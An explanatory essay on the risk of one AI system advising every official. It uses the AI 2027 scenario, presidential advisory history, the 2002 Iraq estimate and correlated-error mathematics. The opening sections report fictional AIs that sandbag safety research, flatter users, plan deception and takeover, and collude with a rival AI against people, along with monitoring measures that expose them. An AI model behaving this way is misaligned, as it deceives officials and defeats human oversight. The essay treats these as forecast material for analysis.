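# One AI system advising every official, and the loss of independent second opinions

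## The AI 2027 scenario and its single adviser

*AI 2027* is a scenario that describes, with dates, how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 until machines outthink people at everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, the leading American AI company keeps using a system that its safety staff distrust. Within months, that system's successor is becoming the trusted adviser of most senior officials in the US government, and humanity later loses control of its future.

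Governments usually take advice from many people who work for different agencies, want different things and make different mistakes, so one adviser has some chance of catching another's mistake or hidden interest. That chance shrinks if one AI system advises every official. The scenario leaves open how far it shrinks and whether AI advisers from competing companies could restore it.

### Who wrote it, and how far to trust it

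The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it readable. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he disclaims credit for the forecast itself.

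Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe writing *AI 2027* one period at a time. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start.

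AI 2027 is a forecast and, its authors say, "not a recommendation or exhortation". It gets more speculative as it goes on. Up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and they thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. By that autumn they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The adviser appears in December 2027, in this more speculative part of the forecast.

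Individual details of the scenario deserve even less weight. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the kind of goals the AIs have in the story, and said that any specific guess about an AI's exact goal is unlikely to be right. So the scenario is not evidence about how AI advisers behave, but it is useful as an example because it is detailed enough to show where the ordinary checks on advice would have to act.

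The title has caused some confusion about dates. In a note of 22 November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was the year they considered most likely at publication, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other single year and still think the event will probably happen after it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the runaway phase in which AI improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

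Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their forecasts still moved earlier. Between late 2025 and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

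The big revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these figures to calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which on that measure puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By that they mean a system that a company would rather have, working alone, than the best human research team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

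Less than three months earlier, even the group's fastest forecast had given a speed-up of that size by November under a 4 percent chance. Forecasts that change this much so quickly are a poor guide to dates, but the problem of the single adviser does not depend on the date. It requires only an AI good enough that officials come to rely on it, and so few alternatives that they rely on the same one.

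### From a committee vote to an adviser

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that represents the leading American AI firm, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, which is two months behind. OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. Agent-4's goals have drifted from what OpenBrain intended because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and only a small part rewarded honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, even that part rewarded claims that merely looked honest as much as claims that were. Warning signs then appear, though they fall short of proof. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which is odd unless they had been deliberately doing it badly. Probes of the system's inner workings also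 detect a good deal of thinking about deception and takeover.

A leaked memo makes the matter public, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up the lead over China. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 (in the slowdown ending, it votes 6 to 4 the other way). OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain soon runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, all connected to one memory bank, and in December 2027 Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to it. Months later, Agent-5 makes a deal with DeepCent's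 AI at the expense of both countries' people.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write about power, persuasion and the race with China, and do not argue that the officials have lost their second opinions. They come closest in an appendix on power grabs, where they imagine AIs giving someone's competitors apparently helpful advice while secretly poisoning it. The argument about second opinions is an inference from the story, in which one system advises nearly everyone who matters at the same time, and anyone who makes that argument has to defend it on other grounds.

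### The terms

An AI model is a very large file of numbers produced by training. A company can load the file onto as many machines as it can afford, and each running instance is a *copy*. Two colleagues who open the same chatbot on their phones are talking to two copies. Neither copy necessarily has access to the other's conversation, but both have the same tendencies because they came from the same training. Checking one copy's answer against the other's can therefore miss an error they share, just as two travellers with the same misprinted timetable won't find the misprint by comparing notes.

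An AI is *misaligned* when its aims differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be stupid or malicious. A salesman whose bonus depends on signed contracts may know the product perfectly and like his customers, but still not have quite the aim they would choose for him. In the scenario, a written specification sets out the intended aims, and Agent-4 is misaligned because training never got it to hold them in the right way.

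Advisers are *independent* when a mistake by one on a question does not make the others more likely to get it wrong. Two doctors who examine a patient separately come close to this. If the second doctor reads the first one's diagnosis before examining the patient, the second opinion loses much of its value. Independent advisers will often agree, and their agreement is useful evidence because only the facts led them to it.

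An *advice monoculture* exists when many decision-makers take advice from one system, or from several systems that make the same mistakes. The danger is similar to that of sowing a field with a single crop variety, which one blight can destroy. A navigation app creates a milder version when it sends many drivers down the same side street. An advice monoculture can exist even when the advice is honest and good. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* contains one too, because the President and the head of OpenBrain both rely on a later model, Safer-3, which in that branch has the aims its makers wanted.

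The copies of a *coordinated adviser* also share information and goals, so what one official hears fits what the others hear. Suppose the buyer and seller of a house each hire an agent, but both agents work for the same firm and compare notes every evening. The clients only seem to have separate counsel, and neither can find this out by listening more carefully to their own agent.

### Honest error, private aims and joint action

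People often conflate three worries about a single AI adviser: that it might be honest but sometimes wrong, that it might serve aims of its own, and that its copies might act together. An adviser can have any one of these faults without the other two, and a check that works against one may do nothing against another.

An adviser with good intentions but outdated information about a foreign army will give every official the same bad estimate, and will keep giving it. There is no deception to uncover, so the officials need someone whose information about that army came from another source. Asking another copy of the adviser is close to useless, because it has the same outdated information.

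An adviser with its own aims makes errors that favor those aims. It may be right about nearly everything and distort only the few answers that affect its interests, so a long record of accuracy doesn't show that it can be trusted on those questions. The aims need not be ambitious or involve a plan. Agent-3, the model before Agent-4 in the scenario, does not plot against anyone. It has learned to produce what looks good to the people judging it, and on political questions it takes the view of educated elites unless it knows that the user disagrees, in which case it sides with the user. Two ministers with opposite opinions could both consult such a model and have their opinions confirmed, even if its copies never communicated with each other.

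Joint action depends on communication and common goals, and it can be harmless. An honest system that remembered what it had told the Treasury when the Pentagon asked a related question might catch contradictions that two separate staffs would miss, though it would also spread mistakes quickly between departments. Coordination becomes dangerous when the adviser has private aims, because it can then keep any deception consistent across all the officials who might compare its answers.

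In the slowdown ending, the vote goes the other way and OpenBrain locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share. The copies are as misaligned as before, but now they have to write to one another in plain English, on a channel that weaker models can read in full. Investigators then isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions. The versions all give the same excuse, that the research is too complicated for humans to follow, but they contradict one another when pressed on the details. This gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

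This is fiction and isn't evidence about real systems, but the reasoning behind it holds up fairly well. Copies with the same training will tend to give the same simple excuse even without coordinating. They would find it much harder to keep a detailed false story consistent if they couldn't communicate. An official who hears the same thing from ten copies would therefore want to know whether they could communicate and how much detail they agreed on before being reassured.

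## How rival advisers and agencies check one another

A president's advisers catch one another's mistakes and hidden interests, and can suggest a course of action nobody else has raised or bring in facts from a separate source. They also make government slow and quarrelsome.

### What a second adviser adds

Catching a mistake often takes someone who knows something the others don't. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq was developing a small unmanned aircraft, probably to deliver biological weapons. The head of Air Force intelligence, whose service flew such aircraft, argued that its small size suggested it was for reconnaissance. His dissent appears in *Key Judgments* (2002), the declassified summary of the agencies' estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments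 on Iraq* (2004), found that his dissent fitted the evidence better than the majority's view.

An adviser's self-interest is hard to spot, because advice that serves the adviser can look just like advice that serves the president. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, gives an example in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). By the late 1960s only the Army wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political damage of recommending a change, so the question never reached the president and nobody with a different interest had to answer the specialists. Richard Nixon's White House then began ordering formal studies from the departments, and one of these helped lead him to renounce the weapons.

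Even capable, well-meaning advisers can fail to raise options. When John F. Kennedy's advisers first met about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, on 16 October 1962, they talked mostly about bombing the missiles. That evening Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, raised a naval blockade as a course between bombing and diplomacy, and within a week Kennedy had chosen it. Lyndon Johnson did less well over Vietnam. By one account that George cites, his advisers converged on bombing North Vietnam although he had asked them for all the options. Other accounts suggest that Johnson had made it clear he did not intend to lose South Vietnam, so his advisers would have known what not to propose.

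A decision in 1954 shows why it helps for advisers to gather their own information. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed air strikes to relieve a French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, opposed intervention and had his own people prepare a detailed study to support his position. According to George, information about Indochina was remarkably poor throughout the government, and Ridgway's report was the exception. But Ridgway seems to have submitted it after President Eisenhower had already decided to stay out, so any influence it had would have come from others knowing it was coming.

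### Multiple advocacy and its referee

A leader who dislikes quarrels among advisers can centralise decisions and discourage disagreement, or can let the departments fight and accept whatever bargain they reach. George proposed a mixture that he called multiple advocacy, in which rival advisers argue their cases before the leader on fair terms and the leader then chooses. For this to work, the leader must ensure that every serious option has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct breakdowns in the process before they distort the decision.

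George expected leaders to need help with this, so he added a custodian, who in Washington would be the president's national security assistant. The custodian strengthens weak advocates, brings in outsiders to argue for unpopular options, opens new channels of information and arranges independent checks on assumptions that all the advocates share. Whoever holds the job should not be advocating a policy of their own. McGeorge Bundy held the post when Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, and according to one critical account he favoured the intervention. If so, George remarks, Bundy must have found it difficult both to advise the president and to protect the president's options.

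One of the scheme's three conditions is that no advocate has far greater resources than the others. George counted rank and influence, competence, information, staff for analysis, and bargaining skill as resources. Access to the president and allies in Congress and the press also matter. An advocate who benefits from an imbalance may still think a debate fair. Dean Acheson, Harry Truman's Secretary of State, praised Truman for running meetings like a court of law. George points out that the arrangement suited Acheson, because Truman relied on his judgement, and that Acheson thought much less of Kennedy's informal meetings, where he had less influence.

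The leader also has to take part, because advisers left to themselves may settle on a compromise and present it as the only sensible course. There must be time for debate too, and George conceded that the process comes under most strain during an international crisis, when a leader most needs to hear several sides.

During the Vietnam War, a dissenter could remain among the president's advisers and have little effect. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation so regularly that he became a kind of official devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House official cited by Alexander George, called this the domestication of dissent: Ball could feel he had spoken up, and his colleagues could feel they had heard the other side. The White House treated Vice-President Hubert Humphrey more harshly, shutting him out of its inner councils for months after he reportedly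 tried to stop the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965.

George drew his scheme from a few foreign policy decisions and admitted that it needed a broader base. Thirty years later, the review *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* still described presidents as trying to avoid both too much conformity and destructive conflict. It judged that devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity but are hard to use well.

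I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution replied to George in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. Destler (1972) discussed the scheme's limits and drawbacks, and his other writing that year suggests what he thought they were. He and several other observers noticed that officials ordered to supply options can include straw men, so that a president sees three choices but only one is real. Destler also trusted working relationships more than procedure. He wanted the president to build up a strong Secretary of State and confide in him, so that officials further down knew whose word to follow. This is a serious objection to George's scheme, because a contest between advisers settles what the president decides but does much less to ensure that the departments carry it out. However, a president who relies on one trusted person has fewer ways to find out when that person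 is wrong.

### Roosevelt's duplicate assignments

Franklin Roosevelt often got rival opinions by giving several people the same task, leaving the borders between their jobs vague and not telling them who else was working on it. Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins ran separate public works programmes for him in the 1930s and fought over money and territory for years. *Presidential Power* (1960), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt, describes one aide's memory of working for Roosevelt. The president would ask him to get the facts on some complicated matter. After days of digging, the aide would report what he had found and learn that Roosevelt already knew it, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt seldom explained where he had heard it. After one or two such meetings, the aide became very careful about his facts.

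Part of the benefit came from secrecy. People who did not know who else was reporting could not adjust their stories to match, and the suspicion that Roosevelt could check their accounts kept them honest. But he had to do most of the comparing in his own head, and his officials spent much of their energy on feuds that a custodian would have tried to settle. A president with less appetite for gossip could hardly have run the system.

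### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The American intelligence agencies have a formal procedure for disagreeing. When they write a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgement, one office manages the draft and experts from each agency debate it in meetings. An agency that cannot persuade the others may add a dissenting footnote. An estimate typically takes three to six months. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took less than three weeks, because senators wanted it before they voted on whether to authorise a war. The analysts had one all-day meeting to settle the text. No panel of outside experts reviewed it, and a senior official told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have formed an "amen chorus".

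In the estimate, the agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them said it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In its 2005 *Case Study* of the failure, the WMD Commission concluded that these assessments "were all wrong". The only major judgement it accepted was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit.

The agencies did disagree on the nuclear question. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Experts at the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought them poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely intended for artillery rockets. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 about rockets that used tubes of the same dimensions and material. But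 the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the recognised experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, and this second opinion made the CIA more confident in its mistaken view.

The Energy Department dissented about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other signs, including reports that Iraq was looking for uranium in Africa. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which also dissented about the tubes, found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a coherent weapons programme and called the African reports "highly dubious". The commission later traced the reporting on uranium from Niger to forged documents. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were best explained by rocket production and that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear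 weapons after 1991.

Even these dissents were not fully independent. *Key Judgments* shows that State's analysts accepted the technical verdict of Energy's experts on the tubes, then added their own reasons: Iraq wanted very large quantities, its tests of the tubes pointed towards another use, and it had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. Together, the two dissents should probably have counted as more than one independent opinion but somewhat less than two.

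The agencies' apparent agreement about biological weapons was much weaker evidence. They wrote that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents, and the summary records no dissent on this point. According to the WMD Commission, virtually all their information about the laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service was questioning him, and American analysts had no direct access to him. The Defense Department officers responsible for the case on the American side mostly translated his reports and passed them on. CIA analysts gave the reports too much weight because the reports fitted what they already believed.

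So several agencies could examine the evidence on the laboratories and reach the same conclusion in good faith, but their agreement added almost no evidence because they had all relied on Curveball's reports. The commission noticed a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that the president receives each morning. A steady run of reports on one subject looks like confirmation, even if every report comes from the same source. The agencies also shared their doubts less freely than the reports. The CIA had information that cast doubt on the reliability of two of the main sources on the laboratories, but most biological weapons analysts at other agencies never received it. Serious doubts about Curveball also never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003.

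The dispute over the tubes failed as a check for a different reason. The right answer was in print, but Energy's dissent took up only a parenthesis in the summary, and State's came at the end. The public version, released the same month, mentioned that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons but did not name the agencies that held this view. The CIA kept telling senior officials that the agencies disagreed, while suggesting that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. When international inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found that the rocket explanation matched what they saw, the CIA rejected their conclusion and suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

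George Tenet defended the estimate in his *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (August 2003), writing that the agencies encouraged dissent. The footnotes support this claim, but the procedure only gave a dissenting agency the right to record its view. It did not require the majority to explain why the Energy Department's own nuclear experts were wrong, or require anyone in the White House to ask. No one can know whether a proper answer to the dissents would have changed the decision to go to war, which did not rest on the tubes alone.

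Both inquiries looked for political pressure on the analysts' judgements and found none. The Senate committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It called this "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for group members bending their opinions towards the perceived consensus. The commission thought the suspicion was reasonable at first, given Iraq's past deceptions, but that it hardened until analysts demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They then treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment, so almost nothing could have changed their minds. The committee also found that the agencies had not used "red teams", groups that take the adversary's side or attack a plan, or devil's advocates to question the presumption. CIA contractors did analyse the tubes, but they used only information supplied by the CIA and finished in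 one day.

### Whether a dissenter has to mean it

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, so a group can get dissent on demand even when everyone agrees. Experiments on how well this works have had mixed results, which depend largely on what it is compared with.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, spent years comparing assigned dissent with genuine dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered a case about compensation and exchanged views with other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot, a participant who favoured a low award learned that two others agreed. A fourth member, person B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. When person B argued for a high award, participants in some groups believed this was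 B's true opinion, while in others the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, using the same arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers sorted these into the participants' own ideas and repetitions of what others had said.

Because the words were the same, any difference had to come from what participants believed about the person behind them. In an early comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to bolster the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helped to know what the advocate really thought. The advocate's own opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter prompted better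 results than any of the three kinds of advocate.

The result for the first of those advocates is puzzling, because that person believed the assigned argument and still did less good than a sincere dissenter. Perhaps people listen differently once they know that an argument is part of an exercise. A sincere dissenter can't drop the point when the exercise is over, and has also taken a risk by raising it, which suggests that the point may have merit. However, these were scripted exchanges in a laboratory, and a longer list of good ideas doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision about a war.

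Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary. This is compatible with Nemeth's finding that sincere critics are more effective than assigned ones. A leader who has no sincere dissenters may still benefit from appointing a critic.

It is uncertain how far this applies to governments. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, one side builds a complete counter-plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly on working managers, supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that the field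 studies involved leadership and the experiments did not. George made much the same criticism in 1972 of an experiment with 58 mock budget committees of three business students each. The committees decided by majority or unanimity, whereas a president listens to the argument and then decides alone. George thought a leader might be able to keep the benefits of conflict while limiting the damage.

Disagreement can help even if nobody starts out right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem with four candidates. They divided the facts so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever solved the problem. Groups that began with different favourites solved it significantly more often, even when every favourite was wrong, and they did better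 still if one member had started with the right one. To settle an argument, people have to give their reasons, and this brings out facts that only one of them knew. But the groups in this experiment always had the necessary facts between them. If none of the analysts who agreed about Curveball's laboratories had access to other evidence, they could have argued for months without discovering that he had made the laboratories up.

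### What rivalry costs

Argument takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans. Governments can hurry when they must. In the Suez crisis of 1956, after the Soviet Union sent Britain and France a threatening note, American officials drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour. The heads of the agencies discussed and approved it within a few hours, which left time to raise objections but not to check sources.

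People also take disagreement personally. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal friction, which can make a decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart write that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict intensifies.

Some of the friction in government is institutional, because advisers fight for their agencies as well as for their conclusions. When the CIA tested the aluminium tubes, it did not invite the Energy Department's experts. A CIA analyst explained to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the CIA had paid for the tests and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". A rocket expert from the Defense Department told the committee that CIA analysts seemed to want a particular answer from him rather than an objective opinion.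 An agency that treats a dispute as a contest also has a reason to withhold its best information, which makes its errors harder for the other side to correct.

The CIA had an advantage over its rivals because its director also headed the whole intelligence community and was the president's principal intelligence adviser. The agencies had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001, yet Tenet told the committee that he did not know of the disagreement until the agencies were drafting the estimate in September 2002. CIA analysts prepared the President's Daily Brief and CIA officers presented it, so the other agencies had to rely on the CIA, which disagreed with them, to tell the president their views.

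## What a second opinion is worth when advisers make the same mistakes

The combined opinion of the agencies that agreed about Curveball's laboratories was worth little more than one adviser's. Had the agencies been fully independent, each opinion would have added its full weight as evidence. Most panels of advisers fall between these extremes, and fairly simple probability theory shows how much an extra adviser is worth.

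### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result on the subject in 1785. Suppose that three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 80 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4 percent (multiplied by 3 because any of the three could be the one who is wrong). The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for each adviser alone. A majority of five such advisers is right 94.2 percent of the time, and a majority of seven 96.7 percent.

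Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this. If all the members of a group have the same better-than-even chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 percent as the group grows. If the members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. For example, if three independent advisers are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 35 percent of the time.

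The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the conclusion that a large enough crowd is infallible as a sign that something is wrong with the theorems' assumptions. The assumption most obviously in doubt is that voters make their errors independently. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still have heard the same witness or learned the same methods, and whatever misleads one of them will tend to mislead the rest. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Jurors who have all heard the same testimony can at best interpret it perfectly, so adding more jurors won't help if the testimony itself is misleading.

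### The effective number of advisers

The harm from shared mistakes is easiest to calculate when advisers estimate a quantity, such as how many missiles a country has, and the official takes the average. Suppose there are N advisers, and each one's errors average zero over many questions. The average squared error, σ², is the same for every adviser. The error correlation, ρ, is the average product of two advisers' errors on the same question, divided by σ². It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

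The panel's error is the sum of the individual errors divided by N. Squaring that sum gives N squared errors, each averaging σ², and N(N − 1) products of two different advisers' errors, each averaging ρσ². Adding these up and dividing by N² gives the panel's average squared error:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For a panel of n independent advisers, ρ is 0 and the same expression is just σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n shows how many independent advisers would do as well as the correlated panel:

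effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 2 advisers | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 10 advisers | 100 advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
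| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of advisers never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred advisers are worth slightly less than two independent ones, and most of the benefit comes from the first few. An official who already has five such advisers would gain far more from one whose errors are unrelated to theirs than from fifty more of the same.

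The formula is exact only for averages, and only if all the advisers are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. It is a rough guide for votes and verbal advice. It also ignores any bias that all the advisers share on every question, because it assumes that errors average out to zero. If every adviser overestimates every country's missiles by a fifth, the average will be a fifth too high.

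### Why separately made advisers fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software for aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. The calculations behind this idea assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, as worn-out parts roughly do.

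Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed why that assumption is usually false even if the teams never speak to one another. Imagine everyone who might write the program. For each input that it could receive, some proportion of these people would write a version that fails on it, and this proportion measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two of the programmers at random. On an input with difficulty θ, each version fails with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². The chance that both fail on an input chosen at random is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread. So:

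chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens.

The same reasoning applies to advisers and questions. Suppose that 90 percent of the questions an official asks are easy, and advisers get these wrong 2 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are hard, and advisers get them wrong 60 percent of the time. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 7.8 percent. If the advisers were independent, two of them would both be wrong 0.078² of the time, about 0.6 percent. In fact they are both wrong 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² of the time, about 3.6 percent, six times as often.

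Neither adviser has influenced the other. But when the first is wrong, the question is probably one of the hard ones, so the second adviser's chance of being wrong rises from 7.8 percent to about 47 percent. The correlation between their failures is 0.42, which falls between the table's rows for 0.3 and 0.5.

On yes-or-no questions, a majority of three such advisers is wrong 6.6 percent of the time, which is barely better than one adviser's 7.8 percent and far from the 1.7 percent that independence would give. A majority of five is wrong slightly more often than a majority of three, because most advisers are wrong on the hard questions and a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority on them. With fifteen members, the panel does worse than a single adviser. A very large panel gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so its error rate is 10 percent. Eckhardt and Lee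 found the same pattern in software, where adding versions of a program can reduce reliability if more than half of all programmers would fail on some inputs.

Shared difficulty matters even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of the majority below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it would take seventeen.

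Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe shared failures, since their probability varies from one input to the next. The same doubt applies to the effective number of advisers, because two advisers might have nearly unrelated errors on most subjects and still make the same mistakes about one country's army. The model also describes the average over randomly chosen pairs, and a particular pair of programs may fail on entirely different inputs. An official who could find out where each adviser goes wrong might therefore pick two who complement each other.

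*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper, calls the idea of varying difficulty the first major breakthrough in the mathematics of diversity. It then examines debugging, which makes each programmer's version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson soon tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests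 before it was accepted. The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed more than 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

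The students made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several mistakes that others made. Having had the same teachers at one university does not explain the shared failures, since an early analysis found that every common fault affected programs from both universities. The specification does not seem to have been to blame either, as Knight and Leveson had taken one from an earlier experiment and corrected its ambiguities.

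Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their results. They had tested one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience outside their degrees. They concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. They also noted that hardware engineers deliberately look for ways in which supposedly separate parts could fail together, and change the designs to prevent it.

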